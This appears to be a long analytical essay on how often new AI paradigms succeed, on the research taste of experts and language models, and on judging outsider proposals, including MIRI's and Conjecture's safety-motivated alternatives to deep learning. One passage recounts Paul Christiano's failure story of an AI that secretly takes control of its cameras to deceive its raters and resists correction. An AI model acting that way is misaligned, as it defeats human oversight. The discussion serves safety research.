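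Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a way of tracing errors back through the layers, could train deeper networks to do useful things. Banks later used neural networks to read cheques, but most of the field lost interest again in the 1990s and preferred other learning methods. The decisive result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a yearly photo-labelling contest with a network trained on 1.2 million images using two graphics processors. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

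The result was persuasive because other people had designed the contest, the entrants couldn't see the test answers, and the losing methods came from experts who cared about the same score. Within a few years, most of those experts had switched to neural networks.

People who make outsider proposals like to cite the history of neural networks, and it does show that experts can reject a good idea for decades. But a funder who refused in 1970, 1980 or 1990 to bet on neural networks beating their rivals within ten years would have been right. To succeed, neural networks also needed a training method, large collections of labelled images, and cheap parallel processors from the video game industry.

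### The bet on scale

A second doubted idea was that neural networks would keep improving if developers simply made them larger and trained them on more data. Researchers at Baidu published evidence for this in 2017, but many experts still expected progress to depend on new ideas about language and reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss falls as the computing power $C$ used to train it grows:

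$L \propto C^{-0.05}$

Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. This pattern held over many sizes, so OpenAI could predict roughly what a much larger model would gain. Later in 2020 it released GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Before finishing GPT-4, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

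Doubts persisted even after GPT-3. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%.

The success has limits. The curve predicted loss but was little help in predicting which abilities would appear when. Companies have also added a lot to pure scaling since then, including reinforcement learning and tools. Still, the people who believed in scale made numerical predictions that came true within a few years, whereas neural networks had taken more than half a century to fulfil their early promise.

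### Replacements designed for safety

All of these programmes were mainly about making AI more capable. Two others looked for a replacement for deep learning because their founders thought deep learning was unsafe. People in the alignment field started both, so the results are some evidence of how hard the task is even for specialists.

MIRI began new lines of research in 2017, which its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained in *2018 Update*. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. These foundations were supposed to apply as broadly as gradient descent but didn't have to match its speed or efficiency. Soares warned that the new algorithms wouldn't be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI's staff wrote a lot of software to test their intuitions but kept the technical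 details private.

This left outsiders with almost nothing to check. Soares said the results were valuable because they made researchers less confused, but acknowledged that the case for this still rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI called 2018 "a great year" in its annual review. In December 2019 it reported steady progress on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results.

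A year after that, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He added that progress was too slow given how soon general AI might arrive. Some staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few kept trying to rescue the work. MIRI quoted the same verdict in its 2024 strategy update.

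MIRI deserves credit for announcing this only 25 months after publicly describing the programme. Lenat never gave a comparable verdict on Cyc. But because MIRI's work is secret, outsiders can't judge which of the three causes was to blame. The case is fairly good evidence that a capable, well-funded team can fail to develop a transparent alternative to gradient descent, but poor evidence about whether one is possible.

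*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London company Conjecture, took a less radical route. It proposed systems that would, for example, be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would build them from simple parts, and would track and minimize any parts that worked without anyone understanding why, which the company called "Magic". If developers understood a system well enough, they could hold its abilities to a human level and rely on the laws and habits that keep people reasonably safe. The company didn't claim that this would stop malicious users.

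Under the test in Conjecture's proposal, the new systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without much change in how the arrangement behaves. The test is sensible, and anyone could try it on a small scale, for example by replacing one clerk in an insurance office and comparing the decisions. But Conjecture gave no date, task or score for it, and held back most technical details because its rivals were racing to build more powerful AI.

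Readers on the forum LessWrong saw difficulties with *Cognitive Emulation* at once. One asked for a concrete research path, and another said the post sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda. A third thought it resembled the AI that people had tried to build before deep learning. Another pointed out that a small company usually contributes parts that others can add to their own systems, whereas this plan would have almost no effect unless it succeeded spectacularly. Someone replied that being very different was a virtue, since nobody knows how to solve alignment. One commenter thought the project should have started seven years earlier, and another answered that a rival effort to sequence the human genome had started years late, used a different method, and finished at about the same time as the original project.

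Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described something closer to a product. Language models would do specific, predictable tasks inside a workflow that people could read and edit, with a person always involved. The company intended such systems to be less powerful than a superintelligence. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes its chief executive, Connor Leahy, as saying he would use the system to create enormous economic value and offer people whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build general AI. This plan assumes the system is already far more useful than anything else for sale.

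By the end of 2024 Conjecture was describing its goal as "cognitive software". In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compared AI development to maintaining an enormous, badly documented database program, where every change requires millions of tests because nobody understands the whole. They wanted engineers to build AI workflows like good software, from parts that people can understand and test separately. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

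Conjecture's approach has not replaced large neural networks, so its main promise failed within about three years. That doesn't refute the safety argument, because the public never saw a full test. Parts of the plan have become normal. Many businesses now use language models for single steps in a fixed process, though mostly for reliability and cost rather than safety. But the developers of the leading models have since built the autonomous agents that Conjecture wanted to avoid.

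### The bitter lesson

Conjecture had foreseen one of its difficulties, admitting that its path to general AI was slower. In a footnote, it compared Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but needed a lot of specialised human work, with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and was in some ways simpler and much stronger.

Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress later levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and the breakthrough comes from general methods, mainly search and learning, that can use as much of it as they are given. Sutton gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

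Sutton also uses Deep Blue as an example, but to show the power of computing, because it relied on massive search while many researchers wanted programs to play more like grandmasters. Deep Blue was general compared with the alternatives in 1997, but specialised compared with those 20 years later. A proposal can therefore contain some human knowledge and still succeed, but it risks being displaced if a rival can do the same job with less.

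The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still build their knowledge into AI systems, only in different places. The network that won the 2012 contest had a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it is in a picture, and people had chosen and labelled the images. The lesson also doesn't guarantee that today's language models will last. Sutton himself has criticised them for learning mostly by imitating human text, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

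According to the bitter lesson, a new design with rules written by experts may outperform its rivals on a small test, then fall behind as they all get more computing power. Expert systems and Cyc fit this pattern well. This is a problem for designs that are safe because people wrote their contents, since those same contents stop them from keeping up with their rivals.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, gives a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications done in parallel, which the ordinary processors of the 1980s did badly but graphics processors happened to do well. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to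 recognise cats, among other things. A year later, researchers did similar work with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

On this view, a rejected design may only need the right hardware. Chips have become more specialised for neural networks since Hooker wrote, so an unusual design may look worse now than it would have in 2010. She predicts that such a design will improve a lot if someone writes efficient software for it or builds a suitable chip.

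Two of the failed projects built their own hardware, which weakens the excuse that a new paradigm only needs the right chip. The Fifth Generation project had ten years and its own machines, built for logic programs. The Human Brain Project developed computers modelled on networks of nerve cells. In both cases, the hardware didn't make up for the lack of a method that worked. These cases don't refute Hooker, because she doesn't claim that good hardware is enough.

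The two explanations agree about neural networks, which are both a general method and a good match for graphics processors. For a new design, an experiment could help to separate them. Suppose its loss follows the same kind of curve that OpenAI found,

$L = a\,C^{-b}$

and that its operations are so awkward for existing chips that only one part in $k$ of the computing does useful work. The curve then becomes

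$L = a\left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^{-b} = a\,k^{b}\,C^{-b}$

The waste multiplies the loss by $k^b$ but does not change the exponent. With $b = 0.05$ and $k = 100$, the loss is 26% higher than that of a rival with the same $a$ and $b$ and no waste, whatever the amount of computing. A better chip could close that gap. If the design instead has no waste but an exponent of 0.04, its loss is 7% higher than the rival's at 1,000 units of computing and 23% higher at a billion. Because this gap keeps growing, a better chip would only delay the point at which the design falls behind.

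A small team can therefore learn something useful without a giant model by training its design and a standard one at several sizes. It can count the arithmetic operations as well as the time and cost, and compare how fast each design improves. If a steady gap in cost mostly disappears when the team counts operations, the hardware is the likely cause. A gap in operations that grows with model size is more likely an example of the bitter lesson. The curves can bend outside the measured range, so the result should change a reader's estimate without settling the question. The comparison can't help with a programme like MIRI's, which published no algorithm to measure.

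A design that clearly failed because the available hardware didn't suit it is still not competitive, since developing chips and the software for them takes years and a great deal of money. Knowing whether the hardware or the design was at fault matters to a funder mainly because it shows what the money would pay for.

### How to form a base rate

The eight programmes give quite different success rates, depending on which ones count and what they had to achieve.

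| Cases included | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Left methods or tools that people still use | About 5 of 8 |
| All eight | Kept its main promise eventually | 2 of 8 |
| All eight | Kept its main promise within ten years | 1 of 8 |
| Without scaling, as a bet within neural networks | Kept its main promise eventually | 1 of 7 |
| MIRI and Conjecture | Replaced deep learning with something safer | 0 of 2 |

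The first row includes expert systems, Cyc and the Human Brain Project, and a stricter judge might leave out one or two of them. The last row is the closest match for a proposal to make AI safer, but it has too few cases to support a percentage. Adding VERSES and ARIA's original plan brings it to 0 successes in 4 cases. Even if such programmes had a 50% chance of success, all four would fail one time in 16.

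The larger counts are also imprecise. If these eight were a random sample, two successes would be reasonably compatible with any true rate from about 5% to 60%. But they are far from random, because people remember successes more than failures. If 100 programmes promised a new paradigm, three succeeded, and historians wrote about all three but only a tenth of the failures, readers would find three successes among about 13 cases. That is a rate of about 24%, when the true rate is 3%. Stories of ideas that experts wrongly rejected are even more biased, because they include only successes. To get a better count, someone would have to follow up every proposal from one source and period, such as all the grants that an agency made for new AI designs in 1985.

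Vague promises are hard to judge fairly, even for people who try to be honest. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compared its progress on an earlier research agenda with what it had expected. For 2016 it had predicted significant progress on two topics and not much on a third, and the opposite happened. Because MIRI had since merged all three into one category, the errors partly cancelled out and the forecasts looked more accurate than they were. MIRI pointed this out and said the result should count as "multiple prediction failures". Many proposers would not notice such a problem or would not report it. A promise to make AI "more trustworthy" can't fail, so it shouldn't be counted in a base rate until someone gives it a date and a measure.

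Two other problems make the record look worse than it is. First, successful ideas often lose their names. Banks and insurers run a lot of software descended from expert systems, but few people would call it AI. Second, ideas that succeed late look like failures until then. A count in 1985 would have listed neural networks as a failure, and Conjecture's ideas have had only three years. The fair historical entry for a young programme is therefore "not yet". But a success that arrives after 50 years may be no use to someone worried about AI risk, which was one of Soares's reasons for giving up. This makes the ten-year row more relevant to safety than the row without a time limit.

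One success in eight would be 12.5%. If each remembered failure stands for between three and ten actual ones, the rate falls to between 1 in 22 and 1 in 71, or roughly 1 to 5%. This is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a proposal will displace the leading approach within a decade. It rests on a guess about how many failures people forget and on a single success, scaling, which doesn't count if it is regarded as an extension of neural networks. A proposal is much more likely to leave behind a useful component, and the chance may be above half for programmes as large as these.

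Strong evidence can quickly raise a low initial probability. Suppose a proposal with a 2% chance of success produces a result that is ten times as likely if the proposal will eventually succeed as if it won't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a chance of about 17%. A win like the one in 2012, on a test that rivals had designed and were trying hard to win, would change the odds a lot. A polished demonstration chosen by the proposer would barely change them, since plenty of the failed programmes had one.

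## Research taste and how well it predicts results

A starting estimate of 1 to 5% is the same for every new paradigm. Improving on it requires judging whether a particular proposal will work, usually before anyone has run a decisive experiment. Researchers call this skill research taste, and experts often rely on it when they turn down an outsider proposal. Several studies have measured parts of it. Experts did poorly at predicting which of two similar ideas would win. The case for trusting an expert who can point to a specific flaw is stronger, but it rests more on logic than on data.

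### What researchers mean by taste

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave the classic account of research taste in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a promising way to attack it, which ruled out antigravity despite its great potential consequences. He thought the best scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

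In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Many researchers use the word more broadly. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical safety research), calls it the intuition that "guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". In this sense, taste also includes designing informative experiments, noticing which odd results matter, and knowing when to give up.

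Paul Christiano uses his judgement mainly to look for failures. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between inventing a way to align an AI and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. This requires less judgement than predicting which idea will succeed.

### Why taste is slow to learn

Researchers develop taste by guessing which ideas will work, seeing what happens, and guessing slightly better next time. But Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so they get feedback only a few times a year. At three a year, someone with ten years' experience has seen about 30 of their own ideas succeed or fail. Small experiments can give results within hours, so researchers learn to design experiments much faster than they learn to choose projects.

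Olah's exercises are meant to provide more feedback, even if it is less reliable. A student can list ideas for a mentor to rate from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when other people try ideas the student also had. A mentor can rate ten ideas in an hour, but the student learns the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. Olah warns that collaborators and advisers shape a researcher's taste, and suggests working out the strongest version of a rival school's view. He also quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who says most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

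The feedback problem is much worse for a new paradigm. Neural networks took more than 50 years to beat their rivals decisively, so nobody has seen the outcomes of enough such attempts to learn from them. Today's AI researchers have learned mostly from experience with large neural networks. They may know very well which change to a network's training will help, but they have no comparable experience with systems that don't use gradient descent.

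*Two rules for good research taste* shows how a preference for the current approach can become part of taste. It advises researchers to use deep learning and says "it is a bad idea to try to reinvent the foundations of AI". This is sensible advice for most students, but it isn't evidence against a particular new paradigm, since it would count against all of them equally. The rule makes an exception for strong results or a good intuition about why a new approach would work, in which case the argument is about those results or that intuition. An outsider's taste has the same limitation if it comes from another field, such as neuroscience.

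### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas that had competed in the same published paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Twenty-five experts on language models, five for each of five topics, read descriptions of the ideas in 45 pairs and predicted which idea in each pair had won on more of the paper's tests. About two thirds of the experts had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The majority of each panel picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as random guessing.

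With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is wide. For a proportion $p$ and $n$ pairs, the 95% margin is about

$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.489 \times 0.511}{45}} \approx 0.146$

The panels' true accuracy on such pairs could therefore be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. The result rules out an accuracy of 75%, but not a modest and useful level of skill.

Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which sounds like a shared view of what makes an idea good. But each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. Five people tossing coins can produce 32 combinations of votes. Two are unanimous, 10 split four to one, and 20 split three to two, so the average agreement with the majority is

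$\frac{2 \times 5 + 10 \times 4 + 20 \times 3}{32 \times 5} \approx 0.69$

The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than people voting at random.

Wen and colleagues also built a system from the language model GPT-4.1. They trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It picked the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%, with a margin of error from about 50% to 78%), seven more than the expert panels. That lead is suggestive but not conclusive. If the system and the experts made their mistakes independently, we would expect about 15 pairs that only the system got right and 8 that only the experts got right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

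The system scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be luck. The 45 pairs the experts judged were probably harder than average, and the experts might have done better on the rest. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. That fits the idea that taste comes from feedback, because a model with broad knowledge of AI research had to train on thousands of known outcomes before it could predict new ones.

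*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found the same pattern with a much smaller model. After training on past results, the model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The main test includes ideas from the same years as the training data, so it partly tests how well the model fills in gaps in a known field. Neither study shows that the skill carries over to designs unlike anything in the training data. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, and it scored 63.6%, but with so few pairs the margin of error includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. Those ideas were also all new ways of prompting language models.

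Some evidence suggests that people can do better on a different kind of question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people answered yes-or-no questions about advances in AI and got 73.0% right, while GPT-4o, by then an old model, got 52.5% from the same information. Many of the advances had already happened by the time people answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but those who had kept up with the field may have known more than they realised.

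### How large an effect, and which experiment next

Funders care about how large an improvement is as well as which idea is best. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine learning competitions. Roughly half were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Five models then predicted each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained 49% of the variance in the outcomes. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, picking the idea with the highest predicted improvement from a large batch would give about $\sqrt{0.49} = 70\%$ of the gain from picking the true best.

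When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Some of this gap, which Bansal and colleagues call underestimation, is unavoidable. A well-calibrated forecaster that can explain half the variance will on average predict only about half of a very large change, because it has no way to predict the rest. By that measure, Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. The same limit applies to anyone judging a proposal that would change a great deal if it worked, since unusually large successes tend to be ones that nobody fully predicted.

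Some errors were large. To worsen the results of a program that identifies dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold increase in a setting that discourages complicated solutions. Opus 5.5 expected the score to fall by 1.3 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.0. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so chance accounts for part of the errors. They also had no human forecasters for comparison.

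AI systems already do well at a narrower part of research taste, which is choosing experiments when feedback is quick. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems. Each participant chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, and participants could change course after every result.

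Models did less well when they had to choose before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers, propose five small experiments at a time and rank them, then had other agents attempt all 415 experiments. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than whichever experiment the model had listed first. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, so the study provides very little evidence about how well models judge new directions.

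### Ratings before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas hold up after someone carries the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas written by people and by an AI system, without knowing which were which, and had preferred the AI's. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers on their results. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

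| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Excitement, before the work | 4.40 | 5.65 |
| Excitement, after the work | 4.48 | 3.90 |

The AI ideas lost about 2.0 points overall and the human ideas 0.6, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas moved ahead at the end, but their lead is not significant when each project counts once. It is significant if all 181 reviews count as separate evidence, although reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

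On most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI-generated ideas, the ones that had seemed most exciting even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. All the ideas were about prompting language models, which the reviewers knew well, so ratings of an unfamiliar paradigm are unlikely to be more reliable. A polished proposal may also mislead reviewers, because people can now use a language model to write one, and the AI-generated ideas in this study looked better on paper than they turned out to be.

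Reviewers also missed problems that they might have caught before the work was done. At that stage, they often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing costs. One reviewer complained that an AI-written method was very expensive to run, a problem that a rough calculation can sometimes reveal in advance.

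### How often reviewers agree

If taste reflects something real about an idea, two groups of experts should usually agree about it. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23%) in 2021. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

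In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The papers already contained results, so the reviewers had more evidence than they would have for a proposal.

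Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a correlation of 0.22 among rejected ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. This is some of the best evidence for trusting experts' criticism more than their enthusiasm, but it isn't strong. A correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in citations, citations measure attention as well as quality, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

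Safety researchers seem to disagree at least as much. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten of them, with six months to four years of experience, to score AI-written proposals for safety research. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from another reviewing pair agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher had discussed the proposals with a colleague and then reported strong confidence. It reached 77% on a selected set of proposal pairs in which the first researcher was also sure of a large difference.

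Low agreement is compatible with some skill. If each pair of proposals has a right answer, and two judges each find it with probability $a$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

$a^2 + (1-a)^2$

If two judges are equally accurate and make mistakes independently when choosing between two proposals, an agreement rate of 53% means each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% means about 80%. But judges who share a mistake also agree, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. A funder can reasonably give more weight to a safety researcher who is still confident after talking to someone who disagreed. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence.

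### Finding a fatal flaw

Most of these studies asked people to compare or score ideas. But an expert who rejects an outsider proposal often argues that it can't work because of a particular flaw. In principle, this should be easier than predicting success, which requires weighing everything that could help or hurt. One sound objection is enough to refute a claim, and the expert can write it down so that others can check it without trusting the expert's taste.

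Christiano's method relies on this asymmetry. He rejects an algorithm if he can think of any plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction, or in which it can't compete with unsafe rivals. He says it is often easier to think of one such story than to work out how an algorithm will behave in practice. For example, he can see a problem, without building anything, with an AI that makes plans by predicting what its cameras will show while people rate the predicted videos. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it could find a plan that secretly gains control of the cameras and shows a fiction that looks better than any real future.

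Failure stories can be wrong too, so Christiano fills in the details to see whether they still make sense. In one story, an AI learned to predict the world by simulating it atom by atom. He then realized this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A less extreme version of the story was still plausible, so he continued to consider the algorithm flawed. An expert who dismisses a proposal in one sentence hasn't checked the details in this way.

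His standard is also deliberately strict. He wants an algorithm that would work in the worst case, and he rejects training on human feedback even though he is unsure when, or whether, the camera problem would arise. The current approach also fails this standard. A plausible failure story therefore refutes a claim that a new design is safe in all circumstances, but it refutes a claim that the design is safer than today's models only if the failure would be more likely or worse with the new design.

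Some objections that sound like fatal flaws are predictions. Suppose a founder says a neurosymbolic system must have learned the right concepts because all its answers are right. The swapped digits from the exclusive-or example refute this in four lines, whoever points them out. But if an expert says the system will never match large neural networks, that is a forecast, and expert forecasts have a poor record even for familiar ideas. Minsky and Papert's book contained both a sound proof and a mistaken forecast.

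The 2021 conference experiment gives some evidence of how reliably experts find real flaws. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of a flaw they considered fatal. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference conditionally accepted both papers. Organisers of the individual reviews also reported cases in which one committee had found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So a committee's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one.

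The same experiment could show how often committees miss flaws. Suppose both committees find $B$ of the flaws and only one committee finds another $S$. If they work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, each committee finds a share of

$\frac{2B}{2B+S}$

If both committees found the same six flaws and only one committee found each of eight others, the share would be 12/20, or 60%. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report how many flaws both committees found, so outsiders can't calculate it.

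There is even less evidence about bold proposals. None of these studies asked experts to look for fatal flaws in proposed new paradigms and then checked whether the experts were right. It is especially hard to learn how often experts mistakenly see a fatal flaw in a sound proposal, because these mistakes tend to go unnoticed. A general bias against novelty would make them more frequent.

How often experts wrongly reject sound proposals matters a great deal. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are sound, and that experts find a fatal flaw in 70% of the unsound ones. If they also wrongly reject 20% of the sound ones, 4 sound and about 28 unsound proposals remain, so the chance that a remaining proposal is sound rises from 5% to about 12%. If they wrongly reject 60% of the sound ones, only 2 sound proposals remain, and the chance is under 7%.

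Without waiting decades, researchers could measure how often experts reject sound designs and how often they accept flawed ones. They could take technical designs that have held up in use but that the experts don't know, and plant a serious flaw in half of them. Each expert would have to describe any flaw they found, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and designs with a record of success can't be very far from current practice. Still, the results would show how often experts are wrong when they confidently say a design can't work.

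## How much it should count that the proposer is an outsider

Experts usually know who wrote a proposal before they start looking for flaws in it. Defenders of outsiders point out that many breakthroughs came from outside the field, and sceptics reply that nearly all outsider proposals are wrong. Both can be right if outsiders submit far more proposals than insiders. Suppose insiders submit 100 proposals, of which 5 are sound, and outsiders submit 2,000, of which 10 are sound. Outsiders then supply two thirds of the sound proposals, but only 0.5% of their proposals are sound, compared with 5% of insiders' proposals.

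### Where outsiders have done well

Some of the best evidence for openness comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving research problems. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems, most of which the companies' own scientists had failed to solve. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. They accepted solutions to 49 problems, or nearly 30%.

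Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked entrants to rate how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This estimate is uncertain, because its standard error is about half its size and the survey reached only 39 winners. But the study shows that people from other fields can win.

Few of these outsiders were amateurs. About 65% of those surveyed had PhDs. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others, and nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on their own or others' earlier solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem with principles from electromagnetism. An expert in software verification who turns to AI safety fits this pattern much better than someone with only a document.

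Outsiders may also stay away from fields they could improve. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared areas of the life sciences that lost one of 452 leading researchers to an early death with similar areas whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase was largest among papers that ended up in the most cited 1%, which rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

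Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the area before. Only six of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel or edited a journal, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars had blocked newcomers directly. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The newcomers drew on research from outside the area, but they worked on its mainstream questions and didn't overturn it. The study therefore supports welcoming scientists from neighbouring fields more than welcoming people who want to replace a field's foundations.

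*Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) reports that most of the successes its model couldn't predict came from scientists who tackled problems in a distant field. Like the two thirds in the example above, this is a share of the successes, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Studies of people who change fields have mixed results. *Become a better you* (2021) found that the further scientists moved from their old subject, the more their citations tended to rise, though some may simply have moved to fashionable fields where everyone gets more citations. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who enrolled in a PhD in a new field were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional impact.

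### Answers that someone can check

InnoCentive's problems came with clear criteria for success. If a company needs a chemical that stabilises an enzyme, its laboratory can try the one a stranger suggests. Success was also easy to check for the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize's judges, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with a clock. Sailors could take the clock on a voyage and compare the longitude they calculated with the known position of the port where they arrived, so the judges didn't have to rely on Harrison's background or Newton's opinion.

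Alignment proposals can rarely be tested this way. Nobody can try out a method for controlling a superintelligence on a real one, and a weaker system may behave well because it is weak. Jeppesen and Lakhani say their results apply to problems with clear solution criteria, and inviting outsiders is much more useful when their solutions can be checked well.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and a test passes 90% of the sound ones. If it also passes 1% of the unsound ones, about 4.5 sound and 10 unsound proposals remain, so nearly a third of the remaining proposals are sound. If it instead passes 20% of the unsound ones, 199 of them remain and only about 2% of the remaining proposals are sound, so after a lot of work readers still have almost no idea which ones to trust.

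Some parts of alignment have good checks. A program can verify a proof, a single counterexample can refute a general claim, and one team can hide a bad goal in a model to test whether another team's method finds it. An outsider who offers such a result is in much the same position as an InnoCentive entrant.

### How experts treat new ideas and unknown names

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They had 142 researchers each evaluate 15 of 150 proposals, assigned at random, and neither applicants nor evaluators knew each other's names. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists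 give lower scores because they notice more faults.

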